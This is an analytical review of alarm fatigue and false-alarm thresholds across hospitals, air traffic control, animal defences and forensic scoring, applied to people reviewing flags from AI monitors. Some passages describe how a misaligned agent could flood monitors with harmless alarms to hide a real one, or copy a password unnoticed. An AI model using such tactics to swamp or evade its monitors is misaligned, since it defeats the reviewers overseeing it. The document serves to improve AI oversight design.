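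An override rate cannot show whether anyone missed a real danger. Suppose that 5% of those 7,098 warnings, or about 355, concerned serious risks. Clinicians accepted roughly 570 warnings and overrode about 6,530. They could have accepted all 355 serious warnings or overridden all of them, and the override rate would still be 92%. This is why Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, set out to review whether overrides were appropriate as well as how common they were.

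Response times are more informative, because researchers can compare alarms of different kinds. In Bonafide's study, nurses typically took 10.4 minutes to respond to an alarm, but only 1.2 minutes if it was for a lethal heart rhythm. Response times also grew by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift. Bonafide and colleagues concluded that nurses were probably using rules of thumb to judge whether an alarm was life-threatening. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* (2026) describes an earlier study by Bonafide, which found that nurses who had been exposed to more useless alarms responded more slowly. But nurses who hear more alarms may also have sicker patients and more to do, which would slow them down even if every alarm were correct.

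*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) examined 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. About 85% were technical, such as a report of a loose electrode. Staff confirmed half of the most severe alarms within 11 seconds and half of the milder medical ones within 132 seconds. Responses to both were slower when there were more alarms. The researchers estimate that an extra 250 alarms in an hour would add about two seconds to the typical response time for a severe alarm and about 50 seconds for a milder one.

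One nurse compared the alarms to the boy who cried wolf. Some of the 20 staff interviewed thought colleagues were slow to respond to medical alarms, while others believed everyone still reacted quickly to the severe ones. The timings fit the second view better, but they are weak evidence about false alarms because the researchers could not tell which alarms were true. They also record when staff confirmed an alarm at the monitor, not when they helped the patient.

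Another limitation is that Johansson and colleagues compared busy hours with quiet ones in the same departments. Bonafide and colleagues suspected that long-term exposure to useless alarms may matter more than recent exposure. If so, a nurse who has worked among false alarms for years will respond about equally slowly in busy and quiet hours, and comparing those hours will miss most of the effect.

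Surveys add little evidence on this question. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* reports only weak correlations between nurses' alarm fatigue and the reasons they gave for missed care. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (2025), a literature review, found no consensus on how to define alarm fatigue, and *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes a lack of evidence on how strongly the number of alarms affects it.

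Some of what people call fatigue may be good judgement. If only 0.4% of alarms need action, a nurse who finishes giving another patient an injection before checking the alarm has judged the odds correctly. The measurements fit this reading fairly well, since staff slowed down most for alarms they had reason to think minor. But the measurements don't rule out that nurses sometimes misjudge which alarms are minor.

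### Does anyone come to harm?

Some patients have died after staff failed to respond to alarms. In 2010, a monitor at an American hospital sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before a patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators said alarm fatigue contributed to the death, according to Drew and colleagues. The nonprofit Emergency Care Research Institute ranked alarm fatigue as the top health technology hazard for 2014.

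Investigations of single deaths like this one show that the harm can happen, but not how often. Nobody investigates when a nurse on a noisy ward answers a real alarm in time, so these investigations cannot show whether patients die more often on noisy wards than on quiet ones. An official ranking of hazards is expert opinion and probably rests on many of the same incidents.

A better test is to reduce the alarms and see whether patients do better. According to a summary by Philips (2026), a paediatric intensive-care unit cut its alarms by 75% and a cardiac unit cut them by 82%, and two years later the reduction was still 74%. Deaths, emergency calls for patients whose hearts or breathing had stopped, and emergency transfers to intensive care did not increase. Philips' *Time series evaluation of improvement interventions to reduce alarm notifications* (2026) reports that alarm notifications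 in another children's hospital fell from 71 to 22 a day for each monitored bed, with no change in calls to the medical emergency team or transfers to intensive care. Philips sells patient monitors and so has a commercial interest in such results, but the underlying studies appeared in medical journals.

These results are good evidence that most of the removed alarms were useless, but much weaker evidence about alarm fatigue. If false alarms often caused nurses to miss real ones, removing three-quarters of the alarms should have made patients safer, and neither summary reports that it did. Fatigue may seldom lead to serious harm, or serious harm may be too rare for a single hospital to detect a benefit. For example, a drop from ten emergencies a year to seven in one unit could be a real improvement or chance. Both summaries describe nurses as more satisfied or better able to respond to the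 alarms that mattered, but satisfaction is a matter of mood, and the claim about better responses is based on nurses' own reports.

Smaller reductions may not even change how staff feel. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) describes a 20-bed intensive-care unit that changed its monitors' default settings and trained its 39 nurses. The targeted alarms fell by 24%, but the nurses' attitudes, fatigue and habits did not improve. The study compared only the ten weeks before the change with the ten weeks after. If fatigue builds up over years, ten weeks with somewhat fewer alarms may be too short to undo it.

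Recent reviews have not settled the question. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) includes a study in which wider alarm limits for heart and breathing rates cut useless alarms by 43% without making patients less safe. In *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) found 13 relevant publications from 2019 to 2025, only eight of which reported original work. The benefits varied, and there was little direct evidence on whether staff became better at noticing patients in trouble or whether the improvements lasted. The reviewers warn against assuming that staff in a quieter unit watch patients better.

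Randomized trials could help answer this if they measure what happens to patients. Nasirmoghadas, Salimi Akinabadi and colleagues (2025) ran one with 75 nurses, but it tested whether a new way of managing ventilator alarms affected the number of alarms and the nurses' fatigue, rather than patient outcomes. A trial at Saint-Étienne University Hospital in France comes closer. It assigns 514 patients either to the usual alarms, which nurses set at their own discretion, or to a stricter protocol with fewer alarms. The planned measurements listed in Decentrialz's *Impact of an Alarm Management Protocol on Noise Pollution* include response times, serious adverse events and how long each patient's vital signs stay at dangerous levels. Dangerous readings are much more common than deaths, so the last measure may reveal a difference with only a moderate number of patients. The trial was due to finish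 in March 2026, but BiotechHunter's *Impact of an Alarm Management Protocol on Noise Pollution and Patient Safety* still lists it as recruiting.

### Crying wolf in the laboratory and the control room

Laboratory experiments give the clearest support for the cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore true alarms because earlier ones were false. Participants tend to respond to alarms about as often as they believe the alarms are real, a pattern known as probability matching. For example, someone who thinks 30% of alarms are real will tend to respond to roughly 30% of them.

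When people respond to only some alarms, whether they miss real threats depends on which alarms they choose. Suppose that 10 of 100 alarms are real. A person who can't tell them apart and responds to 10 at random will catch one real threat on average, but a person who can see which alarms look serious might respond to 10 and catch nearly all the real ones.

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots did a task resembling flight control while a display warned them of possible conflicts with other aircraft. When more of the warnings were false, the students complied with them less often and did better at the flying task, presumably because they gave the warnings less attention. Ignoring an unreliable alarm therefore has a benefit as well as a risk, but the benefit doesn't show up in studies that measure only responses to alarms.

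Wickens then looked for the same effect in working air traffic controllers. Controllers' computers warn them when two aircraft are on course to come too close, and investigators had partly blamed the cry-wolf effect for some collisions. Wickens, Rice and colleagues analysed radar tracks around 495 of these alerts (*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, 2009). Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. If false alerts make controllers complacent, those at the centres with the most false alerts should have been slower to act on true ones or ignored more of them.

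The researchers found neither. Centres with more false alerts did have more alerts that drew no response, but there was no evidence that the ignored alerts were true ones. Controllers had often redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper on nearly the same set of alerts, reported that centres with more false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close to each other. The researchers concluded that there was no need to change the alert system substantially to reduce false alerts.

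Differences between centres may persist for years, so this comparison had a better chance than the Swedish one of detecting fatigue that builds up slowly. But it covered only five centres, and a modest effect could go unnoticed in so few.

The most likely reason for the difference from the laboratory is that controllers have a radar screen. They watch the aircraft continuously and can judge for themselves whether two of them will meet, so the alert is a backup. The student pilots were busy with another task and needed the warning more. Consistent with this explanation, when the paths of two aircraft were hard to visualize, controllers relied more on the alert system to spot the conflict. They also complied with its alerts less. So although the controller study found no cry-wolf effect overall, there may still be some risk in the cases where controllers were least able to check an alert themselves.

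The share of false alerts was also modest compared with hospitals. A controller who knows that about half of all alerts are true has good reason to look at every one. Other air traffic systems are less reliable. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 91% of warnings about low-flying aircraft were a nuisance at the American centres that handle planes between airports. Their estimate depended partly on whether controllers responded, so it may have counted as nuisances some real warnings that controllers wrongly ignored. In a West African system, experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). The results from the five American centres are little help in predicting how people would treat alerts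 that are false this often.

### From bedside alarms to flagged transcripts

People who review flags about AI systems usually work through a queue of transcripts, whereas a nurse has to leave one patient to attend to another. The hospital response times therefore apply best to people whom a flag interrupts, such as an engineer who has to decide at once whether to stop an agent. Fatigue would more likely make someone working through a queue read hastily, opening every flag but dismissing a real one after ten seconds. Prescription warnings are the closest medical parallel, since doctors also have to dismiss them one by one.

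Override rates are ambiguous for AI monitors too. If reviewers dismiss 95% of a monitor's flags, they may be careless, or 95% of the flags may be false. To find out, someone has to check a sample of the dismissed flags, preferably without knowing the first reviewer's verdict.

The reassuring result from air traffic control applies less well to AI monitoring. Controllers can see all the aircraft in their area, but a reviewer typically sees only the transcripts that the monitor has flagged, so can't spot trouble before the flag arrives. A reviewer can still check the commands that an agent ran against the user's request, which gives some of the independence that controllers get from the radar screen. A reviewer who gets only a score and a one-line summary is more like the student pilots.

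The hospital results don't show that a company can safely discard three-quarters of its flags. Nurses and relatives may notice that a patient is getting worse even if no alarm sounds, but an agent that has copied a password may leave no sign except the flag. Unlike patients, an intruder or a misaligned agent might also deliberately set off harmless alarms to hide the one that matters.

Real threats are also rarer in AI monitoring. Sepsis affected 7% of the hospital stays in the 2021 study, and staff on a large ward see real cases regularly. A reviewer of AI transcripts might go for months without seeing a serious threat. None of the hospital or air traffic studies followed people who had almost never seen a true alarm, so they don't show how well such reviewers would stay alert.

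The sepsis studies also suggest that a monitor's score could bias reviewers' verdicts. Just as an alert may make a doctor more likely to order tests, a score of 90% may make a reviewer more likely to see sabotage in a transcript. The verdict will then seem to confirm the score. Hospitals could compare sepsis rates before and after they introduced the new model, but a company that has never measured its rate of misbehaviour cannot make that comparison.

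The hospital finding most relevant to threat inflation is that staff kept responding quickly to the most severe alarms, even where alarms were frequent. They could do this because the monitors labelled alarms by severity and staff trusted the labels. A monitor that inflates threats would make such labels less useful. If a monitor of coding agents reports every deleted log file as a probable cover-up, its reviewers will receive no more flags than before, but they will no longer be able to tell which ones to read first.

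## When is it right to raise many false alarms?

Raising many false alarms is right when a miss does far more harm than an unnecessary check. The monitor described earlier raises 95 correct flags and 9,999 false ones in a million transcripts of AI agents' work. If missing a bad transcript does as much harm as 1,000 unnecessary checks, the 95 correct flags prevent as much harm as 95,000 unnecessary checks would do, while the false flags lead to only about 10,000. Switching the monitor off because nearly all its flags are false would then do more harm than keeping it on.

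### How likely does a threat have to be?

Suppose a case has a probability p of being a threat. Call the cost of a false alarm C_false and the cost of a miss C_miss. If the monitor flags the case, the flag is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If the monitor lets the case pass, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

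which rearranges to

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should flag whatever is more likely than not to be a threat. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold drops to about 9%, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, to about 0.1%. Of the cases that score just above 0.1%, about 999 in 1,000 are harmless, and flagging all of them is still right. *The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) shows that the first steps away from equality have the largest effect. If a miss is only twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold already falls from 50% to 33%.

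Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version of this rule and warns that people often measure the two costs from different baselines. C_false should measure how much worse off the operator is after a false alarm than after letting the harmless case pass, and C_miss how much worse off it is after a miss than after catching the threat. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to refuse a credit card purchase. If it approves the purchase, it earns 2% if the purchase is legitimate and loses the full amount if it is fraudulent. Refusing a fraudulent purchase is worth $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. For a $1,000 purchase, a false alarm costs $40 and a miss costs $1,020, so the bank should refuse if the chance of fraud is above about 4%. For a $100 purchase, less is at stake and the threshold is about 15%,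 so a 10% chance of fraud justifies refusing the larger purchase but not the smaller one.

### Smoke detectors and impalas

Smoke alarms go off when someone burns toast because an alarm too insensitive to detect burnt toast might also miss a fire. Randolph Nesse, who studies evolution and medicine, calls this the smoke-detector principle and uses it to explain why the body's defences, such as coughing, vomiting and panic, so often start when there is no threat.

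In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (Nesse, 2005), an impala hears a noise behind a bush that might be a lion. Running away uses 300 kilocalories, and an attack would do harm equivalent to losing 300,000. Nesse's rule is to run if the chance of a lion is greater than the energy used by running divided by the harm from an attack, which is 300/300,000, or 0.1%. This is the same threshold as before. C_false is the 300 kilocalories used by running when there is no lion. Running uses the same 300 when there is a lion, so C_miss, the extra loss from staying put, is 299,700, and the two add up to 300,000.

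Nesse calculated that 999 out of 1,000 flights by the impala would be false alarms, and he writes on his website, in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, that he "could not at first believe" the result. *The smoke detector principle* (2018) gives a similar figure, 99%, for a defence that does a hundredth of the harm it protects against. Both figures hold only for noises just loud enough to make the impala run. It also runs from louder noises, which are more likely to be lions, so the overall share of false alarms is lower.

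In his fuller calculations, one noise in ten comes from a predator, and failing to flee a predator is still about 1,000 times as bad as fleeing needlessly. If dangerous and harmless noises overlap considerably in loudness, then at the best threshold the animal runs from 99.96% of predators and 91% of harmless noises, and 89% of its flights are false alarms. If the two kinds of noise are twice as far apart in loudness, that share falls to 65%, with almost no loss of safety. So a poor detector may do best with a high share of false alarms, but that share can still be a good reason to build a better detector.

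Error management theory applies the same argument to human judgement. According to *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013), when one kind of mistake is more harmful than another and the truth is uncertain, natural selection favours a bias towards the less harmful one. For example, people mistake sticks for snakes more often than the reverse. Johnson and colleagues extend the logic to organizations and machines, and list other researchers who reached it independently. One of them, Tetlock, argued in 1998 that a state does better to overestimate its rivals' aggression than to assume they are harmless and risk an attack. His argument comes close to recommending threat inflation, and goes further than the threshold rule, which doesn't require overestimating anything.

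### Where the argument stops

The rule treats each case separately, but checking one can leave too little time to check another. An animal that fled from every noise would starve, so *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* (2023) extends the standard model to animals whose energy reserves run down. Reviewers' time is limited too. Suppose a monitor flags 100 cases a day, each with a 5% chance of being a threat, and reviewers have time for only 100. They find five threats a day on average. If the operator lowers the threshold and adds 1,000 cases a day with a 0.1% chance each, the flagged cases include six threats on average, but reviewers who pick 100 of the 1,100 at random find only about one every two days.

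A false alarm takes time the reviewer could have spent finding something else. The new flags looked worthwhile because the operator counted only the one check. A reviewer who checks a case with a 0.1% chance of being a real threat instead of one with a 5% chance gives up a 5% chance of preventing a loss equivalent to 1,000 checks, which is an expected loss of 50 checks. Setting C_false to 50 instead of 1 raises the threshold to about 5%. Reviewers can avoid this loss by starting with the highest scores, but then they never reach the extra 1,000 flags, so raising them was pointless. C_false is higher still if frequent false alarms also make reviewers slower or less careful.

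Another problem is that whoever sets the threshold may not be the one harmed by false alarms. Elkan shows that if the decision-maker loses nothing from a false alarm, the best policy is to flag everything. The bank's $20 covers its own loss from annoying a customer, but not the trouble caused to a traveller who can't pay for a hotel. If that trouble is worth $200, the cost of a false alarm on the $1,000 purchase rises from $40 to $240, and the threshold should rise from about 4% to about 19%. Nesse gives the example of doctors, who may order more tests than are good for a patient to protect themselves from a rare but ruinous lawsuit. With an AI monitor, the harm might fall on a user who loses an account, or on an engineer investigated for sabotage because of what an agent did.

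The total harm from errors doesn't show whether that harm is shared fairly. McKay and Efferson describe an airport guard who gives extra screening to every passenger whose clothing looks Muslim. The guard believes that this describes 99% of terrorists and 20% of peaceful people. If those figures were right and one passenger in a million were a terrorist, only about one in 200,000 of those screened would be. With a large enough C_miss, the screening could still reduce total harm, but the same innocent people would be screened every time they flew.

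The argument also fails when nobody limits C_miss, the harm assigned to a miss. Nesse compares the smoke-detector principle to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. As C_miss grows, the threshold approaches zero, and an infinite C_miss would justify flagging every case that has any chance of being a threat. A flagged case would then be no more likely to be a threat than any other case.

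A monitor can get close to that point with ordinary numbers. In the earlier table of 1,000 sessions, the 941 unflagged sessions contain one real threat. Reading all of them would waste 940 checks to catch it. That is worthwhile if a missed threat is as bad as 1,000 wasted checks, but not if it is only as bad as 900. Few operators could estimate the harm from sabotage to within 10%, so the choice between checking some sessions and checking all of them may depend on a guess.

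Even if missing a threat could do enormous harm, many false alarms may not be justified when the response can also do enormous harm. Nesse notes that fever helps fight infection but can cause seizures if it gets too high. Similarly, a monitor that halts an agent while it is repairing a hospital's network might cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. Small losses can also add up. Many towns ban parking beside fire hydrants, although the chance that firefighters will need a given hydrant on a given day is below 1 in 100,000. Nesse suspects that towns would be safer if they put parking meters there and gave the money to the fire department.

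### "Probably harmless, check anyway"

A monitor can raise many false alarms without overestimating the probability of a threat, p. It can estimate p from the evidence and flag the event if p exceeds a threshold, which depends on how harmful a missed threat would be compared with a false alarm. For example, a monitor can report a 1% chance that a deleted log file is a sign of tampering and still flag it with the message "probably harmless, check anyway".

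McKay and Efferson illustrate the point with the actor George Clooney in a singles bar. Suppose he minds a missed opportunity so much more than a slap in the face that he will approach any woman who has more than a 1% chance of being interested. If he knows only that 2% of women are interested, he will approach every woman there and be rejected 98% of the time. His beliefs are all correct, though an onlooker might think him deluded.

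The costs of mistakes can, on their own, strongly affect people's choices. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) reports an experiment with 670 participants, in which the task was to guess whether a hidden state was red or blue. Red had a one-in-three chance, and each person who guessed got a private hint that was right 60% of the time. Participants guessed red 16.9% of the time when both mistakes cost the same, and 58.8% of the time when missing red cost twice as much as missing blue.

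Someone whose hint pointed to red should have put the chance of red at about 43% in both versions. The threshold for guessing red is 50% when both errors are equally bad and 33% when missing red is twice as bad, so the same belief makes blue the right guess in the first version and red in the second. An observer therefore can't infer an exaggerated belief from a large number of red guesses. The participants gave only guesses, not probabilities, so the result doesn't prove that their beliefs stayed the same.

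Reviewers can therefore tell caution from inflation by comparing the probabilities a monitor assigns with what they later find, regardless of how many alarms it raises. If about 1% of the cases it scores at 1% prove to be threats, the monitor is cautious, even if it flags thousands of them a day. Scoring the same cases at 60% would inflate the threat, however few it flagged.

As a second check, an operator could tell a monitor that a miss would now do ten times as much harm, then give it the same cases again. A cautious monitor would flag more of them but give each one the same probability as before. If the probabilities also rise, the monitor is treating the harm a threat would do as evidence that the threat is real.

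Instructions to monitors can blur this distinction. Anthropic tells a monitor to block when in doubt, which affects only what the monitor does. In their loose first screen, Shaffer Shane and colleagues told the monitor to raise the score when in doubt, which would make the score too high if people read it as a probability.

Some monitors give only a yes or a no. McKay and Efferson explain how to detect a biased belief from choices alone, by setting a task in which an accurate believer and a biased one would choose differently. The simplest version for a monitor is to tell it that misses and false alarms count equally, so that it should flag only cases that are more likely than not to be threats. If 95% of the cases it flags still prove harmless, it probably overestimates the chance of a threat, provided that it followed the instruction.

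These tests cover the probability of a threat, but not its severity. An operator can inflate a threat by exaggerating C_miss, which would make even a perfectly calibrated monitor flag far too much. The remedy is to state C_miss openly and separately from the probability, so that other people can dispute it.

### Can it ever pay to believe the worst?

Many supporters of error management theory hold that evolution has biased people's beliefs as well as their actions. McKay and Efferson object that these writers often treat evidence of cautious behaviour as evidence of distorted belief. For example, people tend to expect an approaching sound to arrive sooner than it does. Supporters of the theory consider this error useful because being ready early is safer than being ready late. McKay and Efferson reply that it is better still to estimate the arrival time correctly and get ready early.

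They accept that a biased belief can be useful when an accurate one isn't possible. For instance, the brain circuitry needed to weigh evidence properly might take too many resources. If some error is unavoidable, a belief that errs on the safe side is better than one that errs at random. Johnson and colleagues think such limits are common. Animals and people can seldom keep track of how likely and how harmful each mistake is, and a built-in bias may be faster and need less brainpower than working out the best choice each time. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, also conclude that biased thinking can be optimal, although biased outcomes are not.

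The evidence that people have such beliefs is suggestive but inconclusive. McKay and Efferson cite a 1982 study in which hidden observers watched men and women talk in pairs. Male observers saw more sexual interest in the women than female observers did, though both groups watched the same conversations. At least one group therefore seems to have been biased, unless different life experiences had given them good reasons to start with different expectations. Efferson and colleagues tried to trigger a biased belief directly by describing the results of one state as rewards and punishments, which was meant to suggest a hidden agent. This had no detectable effect on people's guesses, though the researchers acknowledge that the wording may have been too weak.

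The case for biased beliefs is much weaker for software, because a developer can usually store the probability and the threshold as separate numbers. Even so, developers often introduce the bias by accident. When threats are rare in the training data, developers commonly discard harmless examples or duplicate threats until there are equal numbers of each. The resulting model catches more threats, but its scores overstate the probability of a threat because half of its training examples were threats.

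Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured how rebalancing the data affects models that predict whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. In their data, 20% of the tumours were malignant. With the original data and a threshold of 50%, the models caught about 30% of the cancers. Rebalancing the data raised this to around 70%, but so did keeping the original data and lowering the threshold to 19%, with a similar false alarm rate. Rebalancing also overstated the odds of cancer roughly fourfold, so a patient with a 20% chance of cancer would have got a score of about 50%. If doctors had used those scores to refer everyone above 30% for specialist surgery, the result would have been worse than referring nobody.

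The study covered only one family of statistical models. According to *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* (2026), other researchers found that rebalancing appeared to help some machine-learning methods tell cases apart, but often made them overpredict. In 2001, Elkan recommended that developers train on the data as they are, then use the model's probabilities to make decisions that account for the harm of each kind of error.

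A built-in bias is also hard to remove when circumstances change. Johnson and colleagues warn that biases which suited our ancestors can do damage now that the consequences of errors and their probabilities are different. An operator who hires more reviewers, or moves a monitor from a test system to one that holds customers' data, can recalculate a threshold in a minute. But if the scores have an old weighting of misses against false alarms built into them, the operator must correct them first, and may not know the weighting is there.

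If busy reviewers might ignore a flag marked 1%, the flag can also state the potential harm. "1% likely, but would expose every customer's password" gives them a reason to hurry without misstating the odds. Inflating the score may also work for a while, until reviewers notice and start to discount the scores. Johnson and colleagues describe how this can escalate when two parties respond to each other's biases, with one side exaggerating more to make up for the other's growing scepticism.

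## Do people and institutions see more threats when they are rewarded for finding them?

People tend to report more threats when they are rewarded for reporting and face little penalty for being wrong, but there is less evidence that rewards change what they believe. The best-known experiments changed whom people thought they were working for, what people expected to find, or how common threats were, but didn't pay anyone for finding threats. Evidence about payments and penalties comes mainly from banks, which face fines for failing to report money laundering, and from a software project that used to pay for reports of security flaws.

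### Experts hired by one side

In some American states, the government can ask a court to keep a sex offender confined after a prison sentence ends. The prosecution and the defence may each hire a psychologist to score how dangerous the offender is, and in real cases the scores tend to favour the side that paid for them. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, point out that lawyers may simply choose experts who already tend to favour their side.

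To rule that out, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, randomly assigned 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to the prosecution or the defence and paid them to score the same case files. Each expert first spent 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to represent that side, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. Both sides paid $100 a file, whatever the score.

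One of the two scales was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which runs from 0 to 40 and calls for judgements such as whether someone is glib. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the three main offenders about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. When the researchers compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary variation between scorers would produce a gap that large less than 3% of the time. A score of 30 or more usually counts as dangerous, so a six-point gap could easily move an offender across that line.

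The gap was smaller on the other scale, the Static-99R, which leaves less to the scorer's judgement. It was statistically significant for only one of the four files, according to RSOL Wisconsin's blog post *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013).

The experiment shows that the two sides' assessments diverged, but without a neutral group it can't show whether the prosecution's experts exaggerated the danger, the defence's experts played it down, or both. Some experts showed no bias, as Murrie acknowledges in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

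The cause is also uncertain. No expert earned more money for a higher score, though some may have hoped for more work from the same lawyer. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that being hired by one side can make experts feel part of a team, and can lead them to give more weight to evidence that helps that side.

### Drug dogs and their handlers

In the United States, a dog's alert can give police legal grounds to search a car, so an officer who already suspects the driver benefits from an alert. Ensminger and Papet (2011) warn handlers in *Cueing and Probable Cause* against treating alerts as a convenient excuse to search. If the handler's hunch influenced the dog, the alert adds no independent evidence.

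Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, tested how much handlers' expectations affect the results of their dogs' searches. Eighteen handlers and their drug or explosives dogs searched each of four rooms in a church twice. The researchers told the handlers that each room might contain up to three of the scents their dogs knew, and that red paper in two of the rooms marked a scent's location. None of the rooms contained drugs or explosives, but some contained hidden sausage and tennis balls to distract the dogs.

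All 225 alerts that the handlers called were therefore false. Only 21 of the 144 searches produced no alerts, according to Erowid (2011) in *False Alerts*. In the rooms with red paper, handlers reported more alerts at the paper than anywhere else. They also reported more alerts at the paper than at the sausage and tennis balls, which suggests that their beliefs mattered more than the dogs' interest.

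In the study, the clearest effect of putting paper in a room was on where the alerts fell. The average number of alerts was about the same with and without paper, although rooms without paper had more searches with no alerts. People often cite the study as evidence that handlers' beliefs increase the number of false alerts, but the handlers had reason to expect scents in all four rooms, so the experiment can't show how many alerts they would have called if they had expected none.

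DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, tried to vary what handlers expected to find. They had 20 professional and 39 amateur dog-handler teams search three areas, the third of which was empty. Half the handlers knew there were exactly two scents in total. In the empty area, 40% of the professionals and 51% of the amateurs called a false alert, and the informed handlers did no better than the others.

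This is weak evidence that expectations don't matter. Many teams missed a scent in the first two areas, so even informed handlers could reasonably have expected to find one in the third. In a survey afterwards, the two groups reported similar expectations about that area. Each group also had only ten professionals, too few to detect anything but a large difference. Eight of the informed amateurs had found both scents, so they should have known the third area was empty, but two of them still called an alert there.

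The dogs may have had their own incentive, since handlers reward them for finding a scent. Among the amateurs' dogs, false alerts came about 20 seconds later in a search than correct ones. DeChant and colleagues suggest that a dog that has found nothing may eventually alert in the hope of a reward. Erowid, a drug information site critical of police dogs, describes an official review of more than 10,000 alerts in New South Wales. Police found drugs in only 26% of searches that followed an alert, and handlers rewarded the dogs whether or not the alert was accurate, which gave the dogs no reason to stop alerting when they smelled nothing.

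Some of those alerts may have been correct detections of an old smell. Of the people who turned out to have no drugs, 60% admitted some contact with cannabis or with a place where people smoked it, though for some this was more than a year earlier. Missing records can also make it impossible to calculate how often a dog's alerts are wrong. Ensminger and Papet describe a Florida officer who kept field records of his dog's work only when he made an arrest.

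### Seeing more threats as threats become rarer

People can start to see more threats even when they gain nothing from finding them. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, that share then fell in steps to 6%, and by the end they were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a steady mix judged the dots the same way throughout.

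The researchers found the same pattern with threats. In one study, 48 students judged whether the person in each of 800 computer-generated faces was a threat. When threatening faces became rarer, the students began to count milder faces as threats. In another study, participants acting as an ethics board reviewed 240 research proposals and rejected more of the ambiguous ones once clearly unethical proposals became rare.

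To try to remove the effect in the dot task, Levari and colleagues warned some students that blue dots would become less common. They told others to judge each colour the same way every time it appeared, and offered some of these students $10 for being among the five most consistent. The students' idea of blue still widened in every group.

The bonus may have helped a little. On the researchers' statistical measure, the effect was about 30% smaller in the group offered the bonus, and about 25% larger in the group only told to be consistent, than among students who got no special instruction. A small chance of winning $10 is a weak incentive, so the study doesn't show what a larger payment would do.

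The samples were small, with 21 to 91 participants in each dot study. The researchers also acknowledge that the questions had no objectively correct answers. There is no exact point at which purple becomes blue, and a participant might reasonably take "blue" to mean "blue compared with the others". Such a relative standard is harder to justify when deciding whether a transaction is fraudulent.

Other researchers have since found the same effect, but it depends on feedback. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people widened the rare category when they weren't told whether their answers were right and narrowed it when they were.

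Tasks closer to real work have produced weaker results. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large group of online volunteers judged pictures of skin lesions, and the widening without feedback was too small to be statistically significant. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Caruso and colleagues report that neither experts nor novices looking for cancerous blood cells changed their standards reliably without feedback. Researchers still want more direct replications of the 2018 studies. In 2026, a researcher who had reproduced the first dot study nominated the paper for replication on FORRT, an open-science site, but he also mentioned a student's failed attempt.

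If the effect carries over to security work, a team that makes attacks rare might start treating minor events as attacks. It would then underestimate its success, even if its members were honest and nobody's budget depended on the number of threats.

### When people miss rare threats instead

In visual search experiments, people usually miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early study in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and American airport screeners show the effect too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

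Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which may mean researchers published striking results more readily. Caruso and colleagues also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

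Some of this reluctance is reasonable, because a vague shape on an X-ray is less likely to be a gun when fewer bags contain guns. But letting the bag through for that reason alone would be a mistake, since missing a gun does far more harm than an unnecessary search.

Other misses have no such justification, because the screener never looked at the gun and so couldn't weigh the evidence. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer of the objects in each image when targets are rare.

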